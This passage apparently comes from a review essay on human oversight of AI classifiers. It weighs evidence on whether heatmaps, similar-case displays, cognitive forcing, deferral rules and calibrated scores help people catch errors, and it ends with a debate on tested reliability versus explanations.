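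The 23 positive results for decisions overstate the benefit of explanations, because some of them do not isolate the effect of explanations. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first without AI, then with AI predictions, and finally with predictions and SmoothGrad heatmaps. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% and then to 88.5%. Ud Din and colleagues count the full 6-point rise as a positive effect, but 5.2 points came from the predictions. The heatmaps added only 0.8 points, which was not statistically significant.

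In the same study, 31% of the changes that explanations prompted were wrong. This is consistent with a small gain if the heatmaps changed few decisions. A gain of 0.8 points across 875 readings is about 7 more correct answers. If the other 69% of changes all corrected errors, about 18 changes would produce that gain, with roughly two errors corrected for each one introduced. The heatmaps may therefore have contained some useful information but seldom affected the outcome. The review does not report how often surgeons overrode right and wrong predictions, which is needed to tell whether d′ changed.

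The other well-designed studies of heatmaps point the same way. In one, 28 clinicians judged breast images, and their accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. The review also describes an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, which it left out of its main count because people had designed the explanations by hand. Heatmaps, with or without numerical information, did not reduce the radiologists' over-reliance on wrong suggestions. Since the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions as often as before, any gain in sensitivity could only have come from accepting more of the right ones.

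One reason may be that explanations get no extra attention when they could help most. In an eye-tracking study, physicians did not look at heatmaps more when the AI's advice was unsafe. People may also misjudge how well they understand what they are shown. When 27 ophthalmologists interpreted six kinds of AI output, they often rated their understanding higher than their test results justified.

Ud Din and colleagues report more encouraging results for explanations that show similar cases or name clinical concepts, but these results come from fewer studies, many of them small. The largest comparison, with 118 non-expert participants, found that images edited to show what would have changed the classifier's answer led to more trust and satisfaction than heatmaps did. Greater trust and satisfaction do not show whether participants caught more errors.

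Of the 51 studies, 33 had ten clinicians or fewer, and only eight had a low risk of bias by the reviewers' standard, which penalised small samples. Studies this small can easily miss a real effect or overstate a chance one. Results from the bigger and better-designed studies are less favourable to heatmaps than those of the collection as a whole, so the large number of positive results is weak evidence that heatmaps help.

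### Experiments outside medicine

Tasks that need no medical training allow much larger samples. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) ran experiments with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from the US law school admission test.

Bansal and colleagues were responding to a problem in earlier experiments, many of which had found that explanations improved people's accuracy but had used an AI that was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI and explanations 74.6%. Anything that made people accept more advice would have raised their score, even if it didn't help them tell which advice was right, and accepting all of it would have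 given them the AI's 87.0%.

The new experiments therefore used cases where people and the AI were about equally accurate. The classifier was right on 84% of the reviews, and a similar model was right on 65% of the logic questions. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every answer whether they were right. The comparison group saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. Other groups also saw explanations, such as words highlighted by LIME.

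On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time. With the AI's answer and confidence score, they reached 89%, better than either people or the AI alone. When explanations were added, they reached 88%. Explanations produced no significant gain on any of the three tasks.

People's behaviour changed in a way that this average does not show. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. They became more willing to accept the AI's advice whether or not it was correct, which is mainly a change in criterion. The paper does not report the exact override rates needed to check for a small change in d′.

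The book reviews were a partial exception. When the AI was wrong, people who saw an explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could judge these particular reviews correctly on their own, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's obvious mistakes taught them to rely on it less. An explanation may be easier to reject when the person already knows the answer.

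Two attempts to improve the explanations made no significant difference to accuracy. In one, people saw arguments for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. They agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but they were not always right when they disagreed. In the other, an expert wrote or selected the explanations.

The expert explanations did not describe the basis of the AI's answer. For the logic questions, a researcher wrote a plausible argument for every option, including the wrong ones. That part of the experiment shows how persuasive reasons affect people, but it gives little evidence about whether it helps to know why a system gave its output. The LIME highlights on the reviews are a fairer test of that, though they did no better.

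In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) tested explanations in the form of rules, which state the features that were enough to produce the AI's output. They recruited 300 people online and gave each 50 descriptions of individuals. Some participants predicted whether a person's income was high, and others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. A third worked without AI, a third saw its predictions, and a third saw its predictions with rules.

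The predictions helped on the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, but not on reoffending, where it was right about 69% of the time. Adding the rules made no significant difference on either task. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, so they had some sensitivity, but the rules did not detectably change that sensitivity or the criterion, which is how often people followed the AI overall. Only 14 of the 200 people who saw predictions were more accurate than the AI, 10 without explanations and 4 with them.

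Explanations can shift the criterion in either direction. They made people more likely to accept answers in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, but made language models less likely to accept restaurant recommendations in the 2026 experiment described earlier. This may be because highlighted words can look like evidence for an answer, while a long account of how an assistant checked a restaurant gives a reviewer more to find fault with. No experiment has compared the two kinds of explanation directly.

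### What the pooled evidence adds

According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a meta-analysis of decisions with AI found that assistance improved performance, but that explanations had no additional effect over predictions alone. This matches most of the larger experiments above, and it depends less on any one task or sample because a meta-analysis combines many experiments. Explanations may still help on some tasks, with those gains cancelled in the average by losses on others.

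*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* also warns that accuracy alone cannot show how explanations changed people's decisions. Suppose the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and people accept 70% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. If explanations raise both rates by ten points, people accept 8 more right answers and 2 more wrong ones, so they might seem to have become better judges of the AI. If the AI were right in only 20 of the cases, the same increases would lead people to accept 2 more right answers and 8 more wrong ones.

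Whether explanations help therefore depends partly on whether people usually accept too much or too little. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites a 2025 review by Hemmer and colleagues, which found that under-reliance was more common than over-reliance, though this depended heavily on context. Where people reject too many right outputs, explanations that make them more accepting can improve decisions without improving sensitivity. The same explanations would be dangerous with a system like Jabbour's biased models, because people would accept more of its wrong outputs.

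### From vignettes to practice

Most of these experiments include far more errors than an overseer of a well-functioning system would see. The system was wrong in 30% of the test cases in the mammography experiment and in just over half of the cases that Choudhury and colleagues used. Researchers need many errors to measure how people respond to them, but people who see many errors have good reason to become suspicious.

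If the participants in that study kept the same override rates with a system that was wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, they would catch 25 errors and reject about 157 right recommendations. They would probably start accepting more recommendations to avoid so many needless rejections, and would then miss more errors. The criterion found in a vignette experiment is therefore a poor guide to practice. Sensitivity should carry over better, because in theory d′ does not depend on how common errors are, but fatigue, time pressure or waning attention could still reduce it.

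Radiologists judging vignettes in an experiment may also be careless, because accepting a wrong diagnosis harms nobody, or they may depend more on the advice, because they have no patient to examine and no colleague to ask. Experiments cannot establish which influence is stronger in a hospital.

Only four of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, a hospital gave 45 emergency physicians AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps while they interpreted chest X-rays for COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians did not change their diagnoses. Ignored advice causes no over-reliance but also catches no errors, so neither the alarming nor the hopeful vignette results predict this outcome well. Another study, at three medical centres, found a significant improvement in diagnosis.

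The largest trial of AI in breast screening shows that AI assistance can work well in practice despite automation bias. According to Sánchez, the Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard reading. Both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, so the gain did not come only from a greater readiness to call women back. The AI also helped cut the reading workload by 44%.

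MASAI compared two ways of organising screening. Its result shows that the steep fall in accuracy in the simulated mammography experiment is not what happens in a screening programme as a whole. It did not test whether knowing the basis of each output would have made radiologists better or worse at deciding when to override it. Ud Din and colleagues found no randomised controlled trial of explanations in clinical care, and no study that followed clinicians long enough to learn whether they get better at using explanations or stop looking at them.

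## What else helps an overseer catch errors?

In most of the experiments described so far, explanations did little to help people tell wrong outputs from right ones. One proposed reason is that a typical explanation still leaves the overseer to work out whether the output is correct, which is the hardest part of the job. Researchers have therefore tried explanations that make an output easier to check, interfaces that make people think before they accept it, and aids that give no information about what it was based on.

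### Explanations that let people check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets a person verify the output. Its main example is a program that answers that there is a way through a maze. A person who doubts the answer has to solve the maze, but if the program also marks its route, the person can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Many problems in computer science similarly take much longer to solve than to check.

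A heatmap on a chest X-ray does not make the output as easy to check as a marked route through a maze does. If the output is "pneumonia" and the heatmap marks a patch of the left lung, the radiologist still has to judge whether the patch is pneumonia, which takes the same skill as reading the X-ray unaided. The heatmap saves some searching, which could help when an abnormality is small and faint, but only when the output is positive. A marked route also has a limit, since it can show that a maze has a way through, but a route that crosses a wall does not prove that there is none.

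A heatmap can still expose an error by marking something absurd, such as an artefact outside the lung in a scan labelled "lung cancer". Fok and Weld give two reasons why this seldom helps. First, wrong outputs often have a plausible basis. Second, an output with a bad basis may still be right, so the person has to work through the case from scratch and saves no time.

They conclude that, for a single decision, an explanation's faithfulness matters less than whether it lets someone verify the answer. For example, a marked route that reaches the exit proves the answer even if the program found it some other way. But someone deciding whether to withdraw the program would need to know how it really works.

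Fok and Weld reviewed 29 tasks from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. This happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three it also happened when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld sorted the explanations after the results were public, and other reviewers might have sorted some of them differently. None of the first five tasks involved classifying photographs.

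### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people choose whether to rely on an AI by weighing the effort of checking its output against the benefit of getting the answer right, often without being aware of it. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

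In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Each maze had four possible exits, and the AI suggested one, correctly 80% of the time. Marking the suggested route made no clear difference to over-reliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but in mazes of 50 by 50 squares it reduced over-reliance and raised accuracy. Routes written out in words ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because following them on the maze took too much effort. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

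In one version, the marked route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong answers. But a program that could detect the crossing could also have avoided the wrong answer. Even without the colour change, the route shown with every wrong answer crossed a wall, so the explanation always contained proof of the error, which heatmaps do not provide.

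These results fit the override threshold of q + k/L, where q is the overseer's own chance of being wrong, k is the burden of intervening, and L is the loss from an error. A marked route lowers q and k, and higher pay raises L. A heatmap on an X-ray may not change any of them much.

### Heatmaps or similar pictures

Similar training pictures can make a label easier to check, because the viewer can compare them with the new picture. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people online to judge whether a classifier's labels were right. Everyone saw the label and its confidence score. Some groups also saw a heatmap, the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class, or a map of the most conspicuous object made without using the classifier. The table shows how often people judged the labels correctly.

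| Added to the label and score | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation heatmap | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of conspicuous object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Similar pictures helped people catch errors when they could see the difference. For example, a bee-eater labelled "lorikeet" appeared beside pictures of real lorikeets, and it lacked their blue and orange pattern. Dog breeds can look almost identical to a layperson, so similar pictures often made a wrong breed look right.

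Two thirds of the labels in this test were wrong, half of them because the researchers had slightly altered the pictures to fool the classifier. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for unaltered pictures in their usual proportions. For everyday objects and animals, people shown only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time, and those shown heatmaps did 2 to 4 points better. The heatmap that didn't depend on the classifier helped about as much, so much of the benefit may have come from drawing attention to the object. For dogs, people shown similar pictures did best, at 82.9%.

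The program chose the similar pictures after the classifier had chosen its label, so they may not have influenced the output. They helped anyway, which supports the view that an aid can be useful for a single decision without being faithful.

### Matching parts of pictures

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen later built classifiers that use the comparison to choose the label (*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, 2022). They find the 50 training pictures most similar to the new one, re-rank them by their five best-matching patches, and choose the most common class among the top 20. The overseer sees some of these pictures with the matching patches marked.

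One photograph showed an ibex, a wild goat, against a cloudy blue sky. A simpler classifier that compared whole pictures labelled it "parachute", because the most similar training pictures showed parachutes in such skies. The version that matched patches relied mostly on the animal and labelled it correctly.

People then judged labels for birds of 200 species, and half of the labels were wrong. The table compares one of the patch-matching classifiers with the simpler one and with an ordinary network that gave no explanation. The last column estimates how many of 1,000 labels people would misjudge if they judged the same way but only 15% of the labels were wrong, which is about the usual rate for these classifiers.

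| Explanation | Wrong labels rejected | Right labels rejected | d′ | Misjudged labels per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.2% | 10.1% | 1.05 | 174 |
| Similar pictures | 33.2% | 3.7% | 1.35 | 132 |
| Matched patches | 53.5% | 14.0% | 1.17 | 189 |

The paper presents matched patches as the most useful explanation because they gave the highest accuracy on a test in which half the labels were wrong. The ranking changes when fewer labels are wrong. Matched patches would then catch about 30 more errors per 1,000 labels than similar pictures, but they would also lead overseers to reject about 87 more correct labels. They would be the better choice only if missing an error were at least about three times as bad as rejecting a correct label.

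These comparisons are rough because each group judged a different classifier's labels on different pictures. In the same study, people without explanations did best on photographs of everyday objects and animals. That contradicts the 2021 result, perhaps partly because the sets of pictures differed.

### How people decide to override

In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked 26 people to think aloud as they predicted either people's incomes from census data or their professions from short biographies. Participants first answered 16 questions alone, then answered them again with an AI that was right on ten. For half of the questions, they saw which features had influenced the AI, as calculated by LIME. For the other half, they saw two similar training cases, with the AI's answer and the true answer for each.

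Participants overrode the AI for three reasons. Some had a strong view of their own, like the person who ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew truck drivers can earn well. Some found fault with the explanation, such as when it gave a feature too much weight. Others noticed signs that the AI was unreliable on the kind of case they were judging.

| Explanation | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overridden |
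|---|---|---|
| Influential features | 16 of 78 | 16 of 130 |
| Similar cases | 34 of 78 | 16 of 130 |

Showing participants similar cases led to twice as many correct overrides with no more false ones, partly because participants could see the AI's past errors. In all 23 instances where the AI had been wrong about both similar cases, it was also wrong about the new one, and participants answered correctly in 20 of them. Lists of features rarely gave such a clear signal, and they often led people to abandon correct answers they had reached on their own.

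The study was small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. It also had no group that saw the AI's answers without explanations, so it shows only that similar cases worked better than lists of features.

When a classifier relies on a spurious cue, its record of past errors could falsely reassure the overseer. A husky in the snow would appear beside pictures of wolves in the snow, all of them wolves that the classifier had labelled correctly. The overseer could spot the problem only from the pictures, by noticing that the animals differ or that every picture contains snow.

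### A direct comparison in 2026

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several aids on questions from the US law school admission test. They divided 80 people into four groups. Everyone saw ChatGPT-5's answers to ten questions, six of them right. One group also saw the model's probability for each option, and two groups saw explanations written by either an expert or the model.

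| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers overridden | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.5% | 37.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 35.0% | 45.0% | 47.0% |
| Expert's explanation | 36.2% | 31.7% | 55.5% |
| Model's explanation | 47.5% | 10.8% | 72.5% |

The model's explanations produced more correct overrides and far fewer false ones. People who saw the explanations were also more accurate than the model, which was right 60% of the time. They still failed to correct more than half of its errors. Each group had only 20 people. The paper reports the same test statistic for corrections and for overall accuracy, probably by mistake, so the statistical evidence on corrections is uncertain.

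Another 100 people solved visual puzzles by finding the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The AI's answer helped them greatly, but adding a written explanation, a heatmap or probabilities made no reliable difference to accuracy. People shown written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's wrong answers, and those shown probabilities corrected 37.5%. But those shown probabilities also overrode more of its right answers (24.2% against 15.8%). Neither difference was statistically significant, and the two groups saw answers from different AI models. In a smaller experiment with similar puzzles, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

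The contrast may arise because people can check a written argument against the text of a logic question, whereas describing a pattern of shapes in words may not make it easier to check. *AI, Take the Wheel* offers some support from question answering, where explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. But Bansal and colleagues found that explanations did not improve accuracy on law school questions, so the quality of the explanation probably matters too.

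### Making people think first

An interface can also push people to think harder before they accept an answer, a method called cognitive forcing. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs with 199 people, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested what to replace and was right 75% of the time. One design made people decide before they saw the suggestion, another made them wait 30 seconds for it, and the third showed it only on request.

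| When identifying the ingredient | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong suggestions | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The designs reduced over-reliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to about 67% when the AI's suggestion was right, which offset most of the gain when it was wrong. People therefore seem to have become more reluctant to follow the AI in general. All the designs included explanations, so the experiment does not show whether cognitive forcing helped people use the explanations.

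People rated the forcing designs as more complex. They also tended to give lower trust and liking ratings to the designs that helped them most when the AI was wrong. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy demanding mental work. Waiting 30 seconds per case adds more than eight hours over 1,000 cases, and may take too long for an urgent head scan.

Helping overseers catch errors may not always make them worse at handling correct outputs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several designs for people writing with AI and found no significant differences in how often people doubted or needlessly corrected error-free work.

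### Evidence for and against each answer

Another design gives people evidence without recommending an answer. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested this on house prices, which participants had to classify as low, medium or high. For each option, they could see how strongly each feature of the house counted for or against it. The strength is the feature's weight of evidence:

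weight = ln [P(feature | class) / P(feature | other classes)]

A positive weight supports the class, and a negative one counts against it. This display improved decisions and reduced over-reliance compared with showing a recommendation and its explanation. But it slightly increased under-reliance, so it did not meet the standard of more correct overrides without more false ones. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a similar tool for diagnosing skin cancer from images.

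A spurious cue can distort these weights. In the earlier example, 95% of wolf photographs and 5% of husky photographs at the original site showed snow, so snow had a weight of ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, in favour of "wolf". At the new site, the correct weight is only ln(0.90/0.60), or 0.41. Suppose a snowy photograph from the new site also shows a husky-like muzzle with a weight of −1.39. A display based on the original site would give a total of 1.55, which favours "wolf", but the correct total is −0.98, which favours "husky".

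Unlike a single confidence score, this display lets an overseer who distrusts the snow ignore that item. Le and colleagues suggest that a doctor could likewise ignore dense hair after seeing that it is affecting the diagnosis of a skin lesion. However, their participants relied more on the displayed evidence than on their own background knowledge, so people may not often ignore evidence unprompted.

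### Confidence scores and warnings about unfamiliar inputs

Overseers can use calibrated confidence scores without interpreting the basis for an output, but the scores can be wrong at a new site. The snow classifier's "wolf" outputs could have a confidence score of 95% both at the original site, where 95% of them are right, and at the new site, where only 60% are.

Developers with labelled photographs from the new site could correct the score to 60%. The overseer would then know to recheck every "wolf" output, even without having heard about the snow. But the score would not show which of these outputs were wrong, because it would be the same for all of them.

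A system can also warn the overseer when an input is unlike its training data. One method compares the network's activity for a new picture with its activity for the training pictures, and warns the overseer if the difference is large. This could catch obvious mismatches, such as the pictures of clothing given to a network trained on handwritten digits. It could also raise needless alarms, since a classifier may be right about an unusual picture.

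A husky in the snow may not trigger such a warning. The classifier was trained on many pictures of huskies and many of snow, and if it relies on the snow, its activity may closely resemble its activity for wolves. The ibex labelled "parachute" had the same problem, because the classifier treated it as similar to many training pictures, all of which showed the wrong object.

Warnings based on many inputs have a better chance of helping an overseer catch errors. Punzi and colleagues list changes in the data among the things overseers commonly monitor. At the original site, half of the photographs have snow, and the classifier labels half of them "wolf". At the new site, both shares rise to 75%. An overseer could notice this without true labels, but more wolves could also raise the share of "wolf" outputs. Someone who knows the site would have to find out whether snow or more wolves caused the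 rise.

### Teaching people where a system fails

Fok and Weld mention that automatic exposure on cameras can go wrong in snowy landscapes, so experienced photographers often override it there. An organisation can teach overseers similar rules instead of leaving them to learn from experience. For the snow classifier, the rule would be to look again at any animal labelled "wolf" at the new site, which was the best policy in the earlier calculation.

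Overseers have to be able to spot likely errors without already knowing the right answer. The rule "The classifier fails on huskies in the snow" is true but of little use, because anyone who can tell that the animal is a husky does not need it. "Check animals in the snow" works because anyone can see the snow.

Developers can look for such rules by sorting a classifier's errors on labelled pictures. Among 1,000 photographs from the original site, they would find 25 huskies labelled "wolf", all of them in the snow. This method works only if the pictures include exceptions to the rule. It would have found nothing in the 20 training pictures that Ribeiro and colleagues used, because none showed a husky in the snow.

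Like a corrected confidence score, this kind of training mainly adjusts the overseer's criterion for one group of outputs.

### Systems that hand cases to a person

A system can also learn which cases to pass to a person. Punzi and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary oversight, in which the person reviews the machine's output. Here, either the machine or the person decides each case. Learning to defer extends Chow's rule by taking into account where the person is likely to be wrong. During training, the system tries to minimise

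(1/n) × Σ [(1 − rᵢ) × mᵢ + rᵢ × (hᵢ + c)]

For each case i, rᵢ is 1 if the system hands the case to the person and 0 if it keeps it, mᵢ is 1 if the machine would be wrong, and hᵢ is 1 if the person would be wrong. The cost of the person's time is c. Training therefore needs examples that include both the true answer and the person's answer.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 head scans, an error has a loss of 1, and a radiologist's time costs 0.05 per scan.

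| Kind of scan | Number | Expected loss if the program decides | Expected loss if the radiologist decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 800 | 0.04 | 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 |
| Blurred by movement | 100 | 0.20 | 0.18 + 0.05 = 0.23 |
| After brain surgery | 100 | 0.20 | 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.11 |

The system should hand over only the scans taken after surgery, which gives a total loss of 63. A rule based only on the program's error rate would treat the blurred scans the same way, because the program is wrong equally often on both kinds. Handing over both would raise the total to 66, because the radiologist also struggles with blurred scans. If the program decided every scan, the total would be 72.

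Simpler systems that hand low-confidence cases to a person have had mixed results. In the 2022 study by Nguyen and colleagues, this raised the ordinary network's accuracy from 86.1% to 88.6% on everyday objects and animals, but only from 87.4% to 87.5% on birds. In the visual puzzles used by Cohen and colleagues, a similar rule would have been 69.5% accurate, compared with 60.5% for people who saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. The researchers calculated the 69.5% afterwards from that group's answers and did not test the rule on new participants.

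A spurious cue is especially dangerous in systems that learn when to defer to an overseer. Suppose the snow classifier learns this from photographs taken at the original site. It is wrong about only 5% of them, while handing one to the overseer has an expected loss of 0.25, so the system learns to keep every photograph. It would do the same at the new site, where it would make 350 errors per 1,000 photographs without the overseer seeing any of them.

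The organisation can reduce this risk by having people carefully check a random sample of the cases the system keeps. In a sample of 50 photographs from the new site, they would find about 17 errors, compared with the two or three they would expect from the original site.

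## Does an overseer need reasons, or is proven reliability enough?

An overseer can use calibrated scores, similar cases or random checks without knowing why the system produced a particular output. Some philosophers go further and argue that a strong record in well-designed tests is enough to justify believing a system's outputs. Critics reply that tests measure performance under past conditions, and that people affected by a decision are entitled to reasons however well the system has performed. Laws on human oversight only partly settle what overseers should know.

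### The case for tested reliability

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium stabilises mood. They prescribed these drugs because patients improved. Aristotle observed that a healer with experience but no theory can do better than someone who knows only the theory.

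Convincing explanations have misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would keep cancer from returning. Clinical trials later showed that this was false. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. More of them developed lung cancer and died than in the comparison group.

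On this view, a hospital that chooses a less accurate classifier because people can understand how it reaches its results may be sacrificing patients' health for an explanation of little value. Defenders of the view would still limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed tests, much as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. They would also compare the system with ordinary care in trials and keep checking it in use.

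Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, develop this position under the name computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing the dose that a chemotherapy program recommends if the program is a reliable process, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. The idea rests on a comparison of two probabilities:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | unreliable system that has been lucky)

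A good record therefore supports the next output only if there is evidence that it was more than luck. Durán and Jongsma list four sources of such evidence:

- comparison of the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data
- analysis of whether a result reflects the core features of a model or is an artefact of it
- the record of earlier successes and failures in building and running such systems
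- the judgement of experts in the field

They accept transparency as a further source but argue that it cannot be enough by itself. A program that produces heatmaps is usually opaque too, so trusting a heatmap only replaces trust in one opaque program with trust in another.

This last argument is weaker than it seems, because if testing can justify belief in an opaque classifier's outputs, it can also justify belief in an opaque explanation method's outputs. The bigger problem is that explanation methods have had mixed results in tests of faithfulness.

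Another argument on the same side is that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms and that people usually want it as a means to something else. A hospital that wants to avoid discrimination, for example, can compare error rates for men and women without knowing how the classifier works.

Durán and Jongsma do not think a reliable output settles what to do. Suppose a system reliably detects that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. Both groups can believe the output and still disagree about which risk is worse. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between being justified in believing an output and being justified in acting on it in their reply, *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, and still see reasons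 for fear.

### The charge of a double standard

Human experts often cannot state the basis of their judgements either. A loan officer may form an opinion of an applicant within seconds, partly from clothes and grooming, and later give sensible financial reasons that don't mention that first impression. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) argues that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are.

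The paper distinguishes the reasons people give each other from an account of the mechanism that produced a decision. "She stayed at home because she is saving for a house" is a good explanation, even though it doesn't mention her brain. Courts and public agencies accept this kind of explanation from people. In 2018, however, a committee of the UK House of Lords concluded that AI should not make decisions that substantially affect someone's life unless it could explain them fully. The committee acknowledged that this might delay the use of deep neural networks. The paper argues that such a rule could keep out better systems in the areas where they would do the most good.

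This is a strong argument against demanding a complete account of a network's internals, but a weaker one against asking what would make the network fail, because people already know a good deal about how human experts fail. A radiologist who changes hospitals may be slower for a while, but will not start diagnosing pneumonia from the metal token that marks left and right on an X-ray. Colleagues can also ask the radiologist to explain a strange diagnosis and check whether the reasons hold up, even if those reasons did not originally lead to it. A classifier may rely on something no doctor would consider, and the same fault then affects every hospital that uses it.

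The comparison with people is also a reason to test both people and machines better. If radiologists cannot accurately report how they reach their conclusions, a hospital has reason to measure how often they are right and to give less weight to their explanations.

### What a test result leaves open

A system's reliability depends on the conditions in which it is used. The snow classifier described earlier misclassifies 5% of photographs at its original site and 35% at the new one. Testing it on 1,000 photographs from the original site would estimate its error rate there to within about 1.4 percentage points, and testing it on 10,000 would narrow the margin to about 0.4. Neither test would show that the error rate is higher at the new site, because the margin covers only random variation in sampling from the original one.

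Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that reliability varies between institutions, citing differences between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen for Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments. A hospital considering buying such a system therefore needs to know whether results from elsewhere will hold for its own patients. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity is a problem in medicine insofar as it makes this question harder to answer or interferes with good decisions by doctors and machines together.

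Using a system can change the conditions in which it proved reliable. A program trained on past patients predicted that people with asthma were less likely than others to die of pneumonia. The prediction was accurate because hospitals sent these patients straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the program to decide who could safely go home, patients with asthma would have lost the treatment that kept their risk low.

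Defenders of tested reliability reply that the program correctly answered one question, but the hospital would be using it to answer another. A trial of the new use would show the harm, but only after some patients had suffered it. A doctor who learned that the program counted asthma as a sign of low risk could foresee the problem without a trial.

### Two spurious cues that pass a trial

The two chest X-ray classifiers are a good test of both positions, because each can score well while relying on a spurious cue. One detects pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital took the X-ray, and the other detects a collapsed lung by the drain that doctors use to treat it.

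| Check | Hospital as a cue for pneumonia | Drain as a cue for a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Misses the fault | Misses the fault |
| Test at other hospitals | Shows a fall in accuracy | Can miss the fault, since other hospitals use drains too |
| Record of use | Looks good while conditions stay the same | Looks good unless someone follows up untreated patients |
| General medical knowledge | Gives little reason to suspect the cue | Gives good reason to suspect the cue |

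The case of the hospital cue supports those who rely on testing. Zech and colleagues exposed the cue by testing the classifier on X-rays from other hospitals, and their heatmaps later showed only part of it. An overseer who had waited for a clear explanation before intervening would have kept a bad classifier in use.

The drain example is harder for those who think proven reliability is enough. Testers cannot test every kind of patient, so they first have to think of scoring treated and untreated patients separately. Twenty yes-or-no facts about patients and equipment give more than a million combinations, most of which would include no patients in an ordinary trial. An explanation that highlighted the drain would show a doctor which comparison to make.

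A heatmap that highlights the drain would not be enough reason to withdraw the classifier, because heatmaps can also mark a tag that the classifier ignores. Comparing the classifier's results for treated and untreated patients would show whether the drain mattered and how many diagnoses the hospital was missing. Explanations are most useful here for choosing what to test, and the hospital should use the test results to decide whether to keep the classifier.

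### Reasons owed to the people affected

When a parole board refuses to release a prisoner, the prisoner will want to know why the board considers them dangerous. They need grounds they can dispute, for instance by showing that the board has misunderstood an event in their past. Being told that the board's psychiatrist is usually right would not give them such grounds. This argument does not depend on whether reasons make decisions more accurate, so evidence of reliability cannot refute it.

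It does leave open which reasons the prisoner is owed. The facts that make a decision correct can differ from those that caused it. A second program could write a good argument for a classifier's output without access to the basis for that output, and a person could check the argument against the facts of the case. Durán and Jongsma similarly argue that patients need a doctor to explain the possible treatments and their risks, rather than to explain the algorithm.

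Such an argument could conceal a spurious cue. Suppose the pneumonia classifier responds to which hospital an image came from, and a second program justifies the output by pointing to a faint patch on the lung. If the patch is pneumonia, the patient has a good reason for the diagnosis, but the hospital has learned nothing about how the classifier will behave elsewhere. Reasons for the decision may satisfy the person affected, but whoever decides whether to withdraw the system needs to know what caused the output.

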